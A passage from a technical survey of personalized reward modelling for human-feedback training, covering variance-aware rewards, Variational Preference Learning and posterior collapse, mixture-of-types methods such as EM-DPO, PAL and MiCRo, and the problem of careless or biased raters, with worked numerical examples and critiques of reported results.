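where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve shaped much like the logistic function. Suppose the means differ by 1. The better response then has a 92% chance of winning if both standard deviations are 0.5, and a 64% chance if both are 2. A second version divides the reward scale into evenly spaced values and gives each value a probability.

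Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which half the labels record which response was more helpful and the other half record which was less harmful. They calculated r², the share of the variation in reward that comes from differences between the mean rewards. It was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The method therefore detected the conflict even though its input didn't indicate which instruction a rater had followed.

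The spread can also be used to make a reward favour harmful answers less often. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on prompts written to trick a model into harmful answers, counting how often the reward favoured the harmful answer over a safe one. A pooled reward favoured the harmful answer for 25% of the prompts. The second version of their method did so for 32% when they scored responses by the mean, but for only 13% when they scored them by the bottom 1% of the distribution. With the bottom 1% scoring, its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the pooled reward.

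The method cannot identify which rater holds which view. Its formula treats the rewards of A and B as independent draws, so it does not capture that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. On a pair that splits raters evenly, its best possible prediction is 50%. A wide spread of rewards is also ambiguous, since Siththaranjan and colleagues count noisy and irrational choices as hidden context alongside differences in what people want.

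A second ambiguity is between the mean and the variance. Doubling every μ and every ν leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the labels cannot determine how large either is. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) resolves this by adding two coarse quality labels to individual responses, one for whether the response clears a low threshold and one for whether it clears a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 50% chance of clearing the second. The 50% chance means that the mean is 1. The 84% chance means that the lower threshold is one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is 2.

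Fang and colleagues trained on four datasets in which raters' votes were often split. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref and tested it on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The pooled reward reached 71.7% accuracy. The version with a mean and variance reached 73.2% without the extra labels and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, one of the versions with the extra labels scored 58.2%, slightly below the pooled reward's 59.3%.

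It is unclear how much of the RewardBench gain comes from resolving the ambiguity. The threshold labels came from a strong public reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 models acting as judges, so the new model also learned from them which responses were good. Fang and colleagues could have separated the two effects by giving the same labels to a pooled reward, but they did not.

### Variational Preference Learning

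Poddar and colleagues go further and infer something about the individual. Their method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), needs several labels known to come from one person, but no name or ID. It trains an encoder to turn those labels into a description of the rater, and a reward model to use that description.

The process starts with a few pairs labelled by one rater, usually two to eight, called the context. A language model converts each response, together with its prompt, into a vector. A small network combines the vectors of the preferred and rejected responses into one vector per pair. An attention layer then weighs the pairs against each other and merges their vectors into a single summary of the set.

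The encoder uses this summary to output a Gaussian distribution over the latent variable z, a list of 512 or 1,024 numbers in the language experiments. It gives a mean aⱼ and a standard deviation bⱼ for each dimension j. A wide distribution means the labels leave the rater's preferences uncertain, for example because most people agree on all the questions the rater answered.

The method then draws a z from this distribution and appends it to the vector for a new prompt and response. The reward model turns the result into a score, r(x, y, z), which the Bradley-Terry model uses in place of the pooled score. A policy can also take z as an input, so that one language model serves many raters.

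Training adjusts both parts to predict the rater's labels. The ideal objective would be the probability of those labels averaged over every possible z, which is too expensive to compute. VPL maximises a substitute:

average over z of log σ(r(x, w, z) − r(x, l, z)) − β · KL(q, p)

Here q is the encoder's distribution for this rater, and p is the prior, the distribution that the model assumes before it has any labels. The prior is normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p. For this prior it equals

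½ Σⱼ (aⱼ² + bⱼ² − 1 − ln bⱼ²),

which is zero when every aⱼ is 0 and every bⱼ is 1. With β set to 1, the whole expression is a lower bound on the logarithm of the ideal objective, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. A larger β forces the encoder to say less about each rater.

Poddar and colleagues found that the encoder needed varied examples, so they repeated each training label four or eight times, each time with a different context from the same rater. VPL can also search for the questions whose answers would be most informative about z. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

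### Why reward scales drift

The rewards that VPL learns for different values of z are hard to compare. Labels don't fix the absolute level of a reward, and they may not fix the size of the differences between rewards either. If a rater's labels never contradict each other, widening every difference makes those labels more probable, so the labels put no upper limit on the differences. Poddar and colleagues observed rewards of vastly different sizes for different z. That distorts the training of a shared policy, because the raters with the largest rewards have the most influence.

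Their remedy is to replace each reward with a probability. For a given z, the new score of a response is

average over alternatives y′ of σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z)).

Each score is the chance that the rater would prefer the response to a randomly drawn alternative, so it lies between 0 and 1. In a simulated maze where raters wanted the robot to reach different places, policies trained on these scores succeeded more often than policies trained on the raw rewards. Dividing each rater's rewards by their mean, a more obvious approach, made performance far worse.

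The rescaled score keeps each rater's ranking of the responses, but it compresses strong preferences. For a single rater it is a Borda count, and averaging it over raters gives the Borda count of the whole group. Using the rescaled scores to build a common reward therefore brings back the distortion found in pooled rewards.

### What VPL achieved

The language experiments measured how often the reward model predicted the rater's choice. They used UltraFeedback-P and a simpler dataset, Pets, which contains descriptions of four animals. The two simulated raters in Pets both like birds most and rabbits least but disagree about cats and dogs.

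| Dataset and language model | Pooled | Distributional | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, cats against dogs only, GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types, Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The figures for Llama-2-7B come from a single training run. In a separate test with one simulated rater, who always preferred the more honest response, VPL scored 77.2% and the pooled reward 77.0%, so the latent variable did not lower the score when there was no disagreement between raters. The 77% is also a rough ceiling for the tests with several raters. VPL came close to it with two types of rater but fell well short with four.

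The two-type task makes it unusually easy to infer the rater, because the two types disagree on every pair and a single label is enough to identify the rater's type. The context pairs also came from a small fixed pool, with 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama-2-7B. An encoder can learn what each label on 16 recurring pairs implies about the rater without learning to interpret preferences in general. Poddar and colleagues compare the pool to a survey that every new user fills in, and they note that labels from ordinary conversations would be a harder test.

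They also set β to 0 for UltraFeedback-P, which removes the penalty for departing from the prior. These results therefore show that a few labels can steer a reward model, but they provide little evidence about the probabilistic part of the method. Without the penalty, nothing keeps the encoder's distributions centred on the prior, which matters for proposals to treat the prior mean of z as a neutral rater.

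### Posterior collapse

With the penalty on, VPL can stop using z. This failure is called posterior collapse because the posterior (the distribution over z given the labels) becomes the same as the prior for every rater. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) was the first paper to report it in preference learning.

The reward model already receives the full prompt and response, which is enough to match the accuracy of a pooled reward. While z is still noisy, the easiest way to predict the labels is to give it little weight. The encoder then gains nothing from describing the rater accurately but is still penalized for departing from the prior, so its means drift to 0 and its standard deviations to 1. Once z contains no information, the reward model loses nothing by ignoring it. Kim and Kim confirmed that replacing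 z with random noise in collapsed runs made almost no difference to the predictions.

To measure collapse, they counted active dimensions, where the encoder's mean varies noticeably between sets of labels. On four-type data with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, VPL had no active dimensions and scored 57.0%, while a pooled reward scored 57.1%. Reducing the penalty to a tenth of its usual weight did not help. Their method kept 82% of the dimensions active and scored 61.6%.

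Active dimensions are not necessarily useful ones. On two-type data, 88% of VPL's dimensions were active, but it scored 62.4%, about the same as the pooled reward's 62.3%. The encoder's output varied, but hardly any of the variation helped predict the rater's choices.

### A mirrored fictitious rater

Kim and Kim's remedy comes from an experiment on Pets. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in every pair of a rater's context, creating a fictitious rater with opposite choices. In successful runs, the encoder's mean for the fictitious rater was close to the original mean with its sign reversed, while the variances stayed the same. This is as expected, because the two sets of labels are opposite but equally informative. In collapsed runs, the encoder gave both raters the same distribution.

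Swap-guided Preference Learning trains the encoder to produce this mirror image. Let a and a′ be the means for the real and the fictitious rater, and let ℓ and ℓ′ be the logarithms of their variances. The method adds a small multiple of

½(1 + cos(a, a′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

to the loss, where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and η is 0.1. The first term is 0 when the means point in opposite directions and 1 when they point the same way. An encoder that gives everybody the same nonzero mean therefore pays for it.

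The method has two further parts. The first transforms the Gaussian into a more flexible distribution through a series of reversible steps. The encoder gives these steps extra information about the labels, split into two components. The component that changes sign under swapping controls how each step shifts z, and the component that doesn't controls how each step stretches z. In the second part, the reward model uses z to rescale and shift the representation of the response, whereas VPL appends z to it.

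With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and four types, the mirror term alone left accuracy at 57.2%, with no active dimensions. The flexible distribution alone raised accuracy to 59.1%, and all three parts together reached 62.2%. Leaving out only the mirror term lowered accuracy by 0.1 points with this model, but by about 3 points with the smaller one. The fictitious rater also contributes through the split between shifting and stretching, and replacing that split with a standard version of the flexible distribution lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 60.6%.

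The gains depend on having enough labels. When the context contained only two to four pairs instead of up to eight, Swap-guided Preference Learning scored 58.1% and the pooled reward 56.9%.

A mirrored rater is also an odd model of a person, because someone with the opposite tastes would still reject a false answer, while the mirrored rater prefers the false answer whenever the real rater chose the true one. Kim and Kim justify the design mathematically by aiming for a model in which reversing the sign of z reverses every choice. If this held exactly, each reward gap at z = 0 would equal its own negative, so all responses to a prompt would have the same reward there and no shared component would remain. However, the extra loss applies only to the encoder, so the reward model can still learn preferences that hold for every z.

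### Comparing the two sets of results

VPL scored 76.4% on two-type data in the original tests and about 62% in Kim and Kim's. Several conditions changed at once:

| | Poddar and colleagues | Kim and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs per type, two types | about 4,000 before setting aside test data | about 27,800 |
| Language models | GPT-2, Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Penalty weight β in the main comparison | 0 | 0.000003 |
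| Pooled accuracy, two types | 47–50% | 62–63% |
| VPL accuracy, two types | 75–76% | 62–63% |
| Pooled accuracy, four types | 53% | 57% |
| VPL accuracy, four types | 61% | 57% |

A pooled score of 62% would be out of reach on the original two-type pairs, so Kim and Kim's data must contain many pairs on which the types agree. These pairs raise the pooled reward's accuracy, but as context they provide no information about the rater. They also make a reward model more likely to ignore z, since it can predict much of the data without z.

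The size of the language model may also matter. On Pets, VPL scored 99.7% with Kim and Kim's smaller model but 75.3% with the larger one, which fits their explanation that a more capable reward model needs z less. The results don't show which change lowered VPL's score on UltraFeedback-P. A run on the original pairs with the newer models and a nonzero penalty would help identify the cause.

### Describing the rater in words

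A vector can carry only limited information about what a person's choices reveal, and people cannot read it. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses text instead. In its method, Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), a language model writes a summary of the rater, and the reward model receives this summary along with the prompt and response.

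The two models train together. The reward model learns to predict the rater's choices from the summaries. The summariser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for summaries that lead to better predictions, so it learns to include details that bear on the rater's choices and leave out others. It can use other information about the rater as well as, or instead of, labels.

Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improved reward-model accuracy by 11–77% over a standard Bradley-Terry reward. With new users and new conversation topics, it improved on the best earlier personalised reward model by 25%. The summaries also work with models not used in training. When GPT-4o had a summary in its prompt, its responses won 72% of comparisons against its default responses.

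Raters can read and correct a written summary of their preferences, which they can't do with a vector. For example, someone whose summary lists a preference for long answers can reply that they want complete answers and don't care about length. The rater has to make this correction because, in training, a summary that accurately describes a bad habit scores as well as one that describes a considered preference.

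### Borrowing scores from similar users

*P-GenRM* (2026) combines a rater's own history with the preferences of similar people. Its reward model is generative, which means that it produces its evaluation as text, from which the method extracts a score. For each response, the model generates m scoring schemes based on the user's preferences and averages their scores. It then finds the nearest prototype, a group of users with similar preference embeddings, and selects the n most similar users. The final score is

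(average score from the user's own m schemes) + (average score from the n similar users).

Suppose three schemes for a user give a response 8, 7 and 6 points, and two similar users' preferences imply scores of 4 and 5. The total is the sum of the two averages, 7 + 4.5 = 11.5. For a new user with little history, most of the useful information comes from the similar users. Prototypes resemble the rater types that other methods use, but this method also keeps a personal score for each user.

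The formula gives the two averages equal weight no matter how much is known about the user. Scores borrowed from similar users can reduce the effect of one person's occasional mistakes, since other people are unlikely to have made the same ones, but averaging doesn't remove mistakes that similar users share. Borrowed scores also distort the result for a user with unusual but settled preferences, and collecting more labels from that user doesn't reduce the weight of the borrowed scores.

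### Adapting in context

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can also adapt to labelled pairs in its input without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. General-purpose models did no better than chance when Barreto and colleagues gave them ten of a rater's labels, so Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer specifically for this task in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. It receives one rater's labelled pairs followed by an unlabelled pair, and learns to predict the missing label.

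Sun and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the methods above. For each labelled pair, the network takes the difference in features and gives it a plus or minus sign according to the rater's choice. It then averages these signed differences and multiplies the average by a fixed matrix. They prove that for some raters the predicted probabilities remain wrong even with unlimited labels.

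A case with one feature shows why. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by one unit on that feature, and a rater gives it weight θ. With unlimited labels, the signed average approaches tanh(θ/2). This is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.91 for a weight of 3, so tripling the weight less than doubles the average. Multiplying the average by 2.16 recovers the first weight but gives 1.96 for the second. The network then predicts that the second rater chooses the favoured response 88% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. With several features, this compression can also change which response the network predicts the rater will prefer.

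Sun and colleagues prove their result only for linear attention, though they describe the problem as a fundamental limit of learning from choices alone. Under the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited choices on sufficiently varied pairs determine a rater's weights, and ordinary logistic regression can recover them. Linear attention fails because its fixed linear step cannot undo the model's logistic curve.

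Sun and colleagues also use the time that each decision took. In a standard model of decision-making, evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when their preference is strong. The average choice divided by the average response time is then exactly proportional to the difference in reward, so a linear step is enough to infer the rater's weights. In simulations with raters whose weights came from a different distribution than those in training, response times raised accuracy from 78% to 89% with linear attention and from 69% to 88% with GPT-2. Accuracy on familiar kinds of raters fell by 6 points with linear attention and 2 points with GPT-2.

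They also used data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 labelled choices from the new people, response times raised accuracy from 63% to 71%. With four choices, they raised it only from 58% to 61%.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably. Judging two long answers also takes reading time, which is unrelated to the strength of a preference. More seriously, a rater who clicks quickly without reading would appear to have strong preferences, while a careful rater who checks the facts would appear almost indifferent.

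### Mistakes in the labels become preferences

Inferring z doesn't separate a rater's labelling habits from what the rater wants. Suppose someone mistakes length for substance and picks the longer response in all eight context pairs. The z that best predicts this person's other labels will make the reward model give longer responses higher scores. The model will then do well on a test that compares its predictions with the person's labels.

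Additional labels can compensate for occasional labeling errors. Poddar and colleagues tested this by flipping some of the context labels given to a trained VPL model. With 25% of the labels flipped, VPL still predicted choices better than the pooled and distributional reward models did, and longer contexts made it more robust. With 50% flipped, the context contained no information, and VPL did no better than the pooled model.

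More labels help identify a rater when some of the labels are wrong. In the two-type data, each correct label identifies the rater's type. If each label has a 25% chance of being flipped, a majority vote with ties broken at random picks the right type 75% of the time with two labels, 84% with four and 93% with eight. VPL's encoder can benefit from repetition in the same way, although it doesn't literally take a vote.

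Kim and Kim ran a similar test on the four-type data after flipping a quarter of the preference pairs. Swap-guided Preference Learning scored 61.4%, almost the same as without the flips. When they removed the part that lets z rescale the response representation, accuracy dropped to 58.1%.

In both tests the errors fell on random pairs, so they resemble lapses of attention rather than habits. Errors that all point the same way would not cancel out. In the extreme case, flipping every label from the rater who values helpfulness produces the labels of the rater who values honesty, because the two disagree on every pair. VPL would then infer the wrong rater with full confidence, and a longer context would make the error worse.

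A habit that all raters share doesn't help distinguish one rater from another, so z doesn't need to encode it, and choosing a different z won't remove it from the predicted reward.

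## Grouping raters into a small number of types

A few labels are often not enough to describe one person's preferences well. A coarser approach is to assume that raters fall into a small number of types and that everyone of the same type shares one reward function. Labels from many people then determine each type's reward function, so any one person's mistakes have less effect. However, the model treats all remaining differences between raters of the same type as random.

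### The mixture likelihood

Let there be K types. Type k has its own reward rₖ and makes up a share ηₖ of all raters, but nobody knows who belongs to it. For label j of rater i, let

pᵢⱼ(k) = σ(rₖ(xᵢⱼ, wᵢⱼ) − rₖ(xᵢⱼ, lᵢⱼ)),

which is the chance that a rater of type k would make the choice that rater i made. The probability of all the recorded choices is then

∏ᵢ ( Σₖ ηₖ · ∏ⱼ pᵢⱼ(k) ).

For each rater, the formula multiplies the probabilities of all that rater's labels within each type, then averages these products across the types, weighted by their shares. Training adjusts the rewards and shares to maximize the total.

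The inner product only makes sense if the data show which labels came from the same person. Otherwise, every label has to be treated as coming from a different rater. Suppose half the raters pick the longer answer 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time. Longer answers then win half of all comparisons, just as they would if nobody cared about length. But two labels from the same rater will both favour the longer answer or both favour the shorter one in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, compared with 50% if nobody cared. This agreement between labels from the same rater is the only evidence that there are two types.

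### Expectation-maximization and EM-DPO

Expectation-maximization (EM) is a general algorithm for models with unobserved groups. It alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting the model for each group. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine it with DPO. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, trains one policy per type. Each policy implies a reward, and therefore a probability pᵢⱼ(k) for every recorded choice. One round has two steps:

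1. For each rater, compute the probability of belonging to each type: γᵢₖ = ηₖ ∏ⱼ pᵢⱼ(k), divided by the sum of the same expression over all types.
2. Set each share ηₖ to the average of γᵢₖ over raters, and retrain policy k with DPO, giving every label from rater i the weight γᵢₖ.

Here is one update for a rater with three labels and two types:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters before the update | 0.6 | 0.4 |
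| Probability of the first label | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the second label | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the third label | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Share times all three probabilities | 0.134 | 0.043 |
| Probability that the rater is of this type | 76% | 24% |

All three labels now have weight 0.76 in training type 1's policy and 0.24 in training type 2's, even the third label, which on its own would have given type 2 a probability of 60%. If the rater had given 30 labels in the same pattern, the probability of type 1 would exceed 99.9%, so EM assigns raters who give many labels almost entirely to one type.

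An exact round of EM never lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can settle on a poor solution. If the policies start as identical copies, every rater gets the same type probabilities and nothing makes the copies diverge. Chidambaram and colleagues start with a rough grouping from K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and acknowledge that the outcome is sensitive to this choice. Shirali and colleagues object that EM adds considerable complexity and has no guarantees.

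Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on 1,500 simulated raters from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each rater answered 32 opinion-poll questions, with answers drawn from the real frequencies in that rater's country. Averaged over the four countries, pooled DPO predicted 73.0% of choices, EM-DPO 73.5%, and separate policies trained with the countries known 74.0%. Knowing the countries improved on pooled DPO by only one point, so EM-DPO had little to gain. They also scored each country with whichever EM-DPO policy had the largest reward gaps on that country's evaluation data, which favours methods with several policies to choose from.

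EM-DPO produced larger reward gaps than the policies trained with known countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest it may have found structure within countries, but a policy can also widen its reward gaps by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

A second test had three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, and only one label per rater. EM-DPO averaged 57.2% and pooled DPO 57.0%, while policies trained with known personalities reached 74.8%. Because each rater gave only one label, there were no labels from the same rater to link together. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the types cannot be identified from two-way choices in this situation, however many raters take part.

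### Assigning each rater to a single type

EM can also assign each rater entirely to the most probable type. This keeps the types distinct, but a type that temporarily has only two or three raters overfits their few labels, which makes the next round of assignments worse.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "leaky" compromise as part of its method, PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering). A rater's labels count fully toward the rater's own type and with a small weight toward every other type. If the small weight is 0.05 and a type has two of 30 raters, the other 28 together count as 1.4 raters, which is enough to stabilize the fit without outweighing the two members.

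PREC is for robots, and its users mark short clips of movement as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. It first trains a shared encoder to predict how the robot's state will change, using no preference labels, so labelling errors cannot affect this stage.

Kim and colleagues simulated 30 users who each gave different weights to three features, such as stability and energy efficiency, and labelled 50 clips. They evaluated the groups with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 for compact, well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. PREC scored 0.64 with two groups, 0.61 with three and 0.54 with five. The best alternative scored 0.62, 0.53 and 0.27, although it had access to the true features. It estimated each user's preferences separately before grouping the estimates, so errors in the estimates carried over into the groups.

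Without the leak, satisfaction among the worst-served 30% of users was lower on all four simulated robots. The largest drop was from 0.48 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others were between 0.01 and 0.03.

### Raters who fall between types

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, let raters fall between K prototypes. In one version of their model, a shared network turns response y into a vector f(y), and prototype k turns the prompt into a vector gₖ(x). The reward of rater i is

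rᵢ(x, y) = Σₖ aᵢₖ · ⟨f(y), gₖ(x)⟩,

where the weights aᵢₖ are non-negative and add up to 1. In another version, each rater has an ideal point, which is a weighted average of K prototype points, and a response's reward falls with its squared distance from that point. As in LoRe, a new rater needs only a new set of weights.

A rater who falls between two types is different from a rater whose type is uncertain. Suppose the reward gap between two responses is 3 for one type and −1 for the other. A rater halfway between the types has a gap of 1 and picks the first response 73% of the time. In a mixture model, a rater who is equally likely to be either type has a 61% chance of picking it, and more labels from that rater would eventually move this estimate close to 95% or 27%.

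For a linear version of the model, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed per rater grows with K. In the earlier bound, it grows with D, the number of dimensions in the language model's representation, which is often in the hundreds or thousands. The result assumes on the order of D² raters, enough to learn the shared parts. For D = 1,000, that is around a million people, far more than any of the datasets contain, though the method can work with fewer.

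Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a version of Reddit TL;DR in which a majority of raters always prefer the longer summary and a minority the shorter one:

| Method | Raters from training | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalized DPO with rater embeddings | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL with two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL's 36-point lead on new raters over Personalized DPO, the DPO version of Personalized RLHF, is mostly due to labels. PAL received ten labels from each new rater, while Personalized DPO received none and used its generic embedding.

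The prototypes contributed much less on real human choices. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between AI-generated images, PAL predicted 70.0% of choices in test data that did not overlap with training data, compared with 68.0% for a much larger reward model. But Chen and colleagues report that PAL beat the earlier models even with a single prototype, so the gain did not depend on having several types. They suspect that strict instructions and a few very prolific raters leave little disagreement in such datasets. When they created disagreement by tinting images red or blue for two groups with opposite tastes, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a pooled reward.

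PAL cannot represent a rater who lies outside the range of its prototypes. If one prototype slightly favours detail and the other strongly favours it, no average of the two describes someone who dislikes detail.

### Types that change with the prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, do without rater IDs. Their model predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Σₖ fₖ(x) · σ(rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B)),

where a small network called the router reads the prompt and outputs the weights fₖ(x). The type applies to a label and not to a person, so one rater can count as one type on a coding question and another on a poem. This makes the method usable on the many datasets without IDs, but it gives up the agreement between one person's labels.

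Shen and colleagues justify the mixture with a theorem about what a single Bradley-Terry model can achieve. They measure cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to each recorded choice. Let ρ be the smallest share of any type, V the variance across types in the chance of choosing the first response, and H the loss of a model that knows both the type behind every label and that type's exact choice probabilities. The loss of a single Bradley-Terry model is at least

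2ρK·V + H.

Suppose two equally common types of rater compare one pair, with one type choosing A 90% of the time and the other 10%. Then ρK is 1, V is 0.16 and H is 0.325, so the bound is 0.645. A single model does best by predicting 50%, which gives a loss of 0.693.

A mixture that isn't given the rater's type also predicts 50% here, so its loss is also 0.693. The irreducible error therefore comes from not knowing the rater's type, and adding reward functions doesn't remove it without some information about the type. The published theorem also averages each type's choices over all pairs before taking the variance. If both responses are drawn independently from the same policy, that average is 50% for every type and V is zero. The proof also works for each pair separately, which avoids this problem.

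MiCRo trains in two stages. The first fits K linear outputs, called heads, on top of a frozen reward model. The second adds a stated criterion to the prompt, such as a request for easy-to-follow instructions, and retrains only the router on 50 labelled pairs per criterion. The router sets the weight of each head. For each pair, MiCRo multiplies the weight of head k by exp(−loss of head k / τ), rescales the weights to sum to 1, and trains the router to output the result. The parameter τ controls how sharply the weights move toward the heads that predicted the label well.

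Shen and colleagues ran their tests on HelpSteer2 and RPR, a dataset in which the better response depends on the criterion. They made separate preference pairs from the ratings on each criterion, so criteria such as helpfulness or humour took the place of raters.

| Model | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| MiCRo with retrained router | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Best MiCRo head for each criterion | 81.1% | 92.1% |

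The heads in the last row were chosen with hindsight, so that row is closer to a ceiling than to a result a developer could obtain. The individual heads also overlap heavily, and the five on HelpSteer2 represent roughly two types. Three did better on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and the other two did better on complexity and verbosity.

One of the ten heads on RPR chose the more factually accurate response in only 4% of the relevant pairs. Shen and colleagues warn that heads can encode harmful preferences and suggest testing each one on safety data, then switching off those that score badly.

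### Sparse experts

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu et al., 2026) keeps MiCRo's architecture and examines what its heads (called "experts" in the paper) represent. On the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, taken from Reddit, MiCRo's router gave all five experts nearly equal weight on every prompt. MiCRo's training includes a penalty that pushes the weights toward equality to stop one expert from dominating.

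Their alternative, sparse mixture-of-experts, adds three terms to the loss that encourage the router to use few experts on each prompt, use all experts about equally across prompts, and keep the experts' reward gaps uncorrelated. Wang and colleagues sorted the Reddit prompts into academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions, without showing these categories to the model. For each expert, they then looked at the 50 prompts on which it had the most weight. With sparse experts, 84.8% of these prompts belonged to the expert's main category, compared with 50.3% for MiCRo and 60.8% for a version without the added terms. The sparse model's overall accuracy was 70.2%, about 2.5 points below the other two.

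These experts correspond to kinds of question rather than kinds of people. The same was true of 20 experts trained on a mixture of public preference datasets. A language model described one as covering competitive mathematics problems and another requests for computer code. Three experts covered advice-giving and had almost identical patterns of use.

Separating the experts made them easier to recombine. Wang and colleagues retrained the routers on 50 examples for each of seven RPR criteria, which raised accuracy by 25.8 points to 72.1% with sparse experts and by 9.4 points to 53.3% with MiCRo. When the experts had instead learned from LMArena, another preference dataset, the final accuracies were much closer, at 79.2% with sparse experts and 76.4% with MiCRo. On PersonalLLM, where the targets are simulated users, retraining raised accuracy by 2.5 points with sparse experts and lowered it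 by 0.9 points with MiCRo.

### Choosing the number of types

A model with more types can always fit the training labels at least as well, so training likelihood alone cannot determine the number of types, K. Chidambaram and colleagues tried several values of K on validation data from each known group. Accuracy showed no trend across these values. They chose four types for both datasets, although one had only three personalities, because reward gaps grew little beyond four.

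Shen and colleagues found that too few heads reduced accuracy, while extra heads did little harm at first but made the router harder to train. They suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated. Wang and colleagues tried between 10 and 50 experts. Experts matched their written descriptions best when there were 30, but each expert's advantage on its own prompts shrank steadily as the number of experts grew.

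Kim and colleagues let whoever deploys the system choose the number of types, K, because each additional type means another policy to test. In the United States, for example, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation and clinical evaluation. K then depends on how many policies the deployer can test, so the groups need not correspond to natural divisions between users.

Even with a sensible K, one type can absorb nearly everyone. A type that starts slightly ahead attracts more raters, learns from more labels and then fits the next raters better. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. When Wang and colleagues left out the term that balances the use of experts but kept the one that encourages sparse routing, all prompts went to one expert, yet accuracy was between 70.2% and 71.4%, compared with 69.6% for the setting they preferred. Another setting sent nearly all prompts to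 one expert and had the highest category match of all 27 settings, at 92%, because that measure covers only each expert's top 50 prompts.

A balancing term prevents this but pushes the types toward equal size. If 5% of raters have unusual preferences, a model that must use five types evenly may group them with raters who don't share those preferences.

### Types made of careless raters

A mixture can also group raters by how careful they are rather than by what they want. Suppose everyone agrees on which responses are better, but a third of raters click at random and the rest choose the better response 90% of the time. A two-type mixture will separate them well. A rater who chose the better response in nine of ten pairs has a 99% probability of being careful, and one who did so in five of ten has a 99% probability of being careless. The careless type gets a flat reward, so it looks like a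 group of people who are indifferent between all responses.

Careless raters who follow a shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer, are harder to tell from people with a real preference. One alternative is to estimate each rater's reliability, as *RE-PO* (2025) does for the 227 raters in MultiPref. Ties cause a similar difficulty, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between raters, forced choices or both.

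The experiments provide little evidence on whether types of real raters reflect values. In the clearest successes, the methods recovered groups that the researchers had created, such as raters who preferred short summaries or red images. Kim and colleagues added errors to 16% and 28% of labels, and PREC largely kept its advantage, but they applied the errors to all users, so there was no separate group of careless raters that PREC could wrongly classify as a type. A more informative test would fit types on half of each real rater's labels, fit them again on the other half, which would cover different topics, and check whether the same people are grouped together. Repeating questions would also help identify raters who click at random, because they often contradict themselves, but it would not identify raters who follow a shortcut, because their answers stay consistent.

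If a type reflects a shortcut its raters take rather than a value they hold, the error carries into any reward built from the types. For example, if 30% of raters belong to a type that adds 1 point per hundred words only because they use length as a shortcut, averaging the types' rewards by their shares adds 0.3 points per hundred words for everyone. Giving each type its own policy confines the error to that 30%, who then receive padded answers. Maximising the reward of the worst-off type could lengthen everyone's answers if that type is the one with the shortcut.

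## Estimating each rater's reliability and bias

Other methods fit a single reward for all raters instead of one per type, and treat the differences between raters as measurement error. They give each rater one or two numbers that describe how their labels depart from the shared reward. Developers usually need these numbers only during training, and the policy learns from the shared reward alone.

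In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene used expectation-maximization to estimate the error rates of several observers and the true answers at the same time. An observer who often departs from the likely answers gets a higher error rate, and that observer's answers then count for less when the true answers are re-estimated. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and three colleagues introduced in 2013, extended this to pairwise comparisons by crowdworkers. It jointly estimates a score for each item and a reliability for each worker.

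### Flipped labels and blunt judgments

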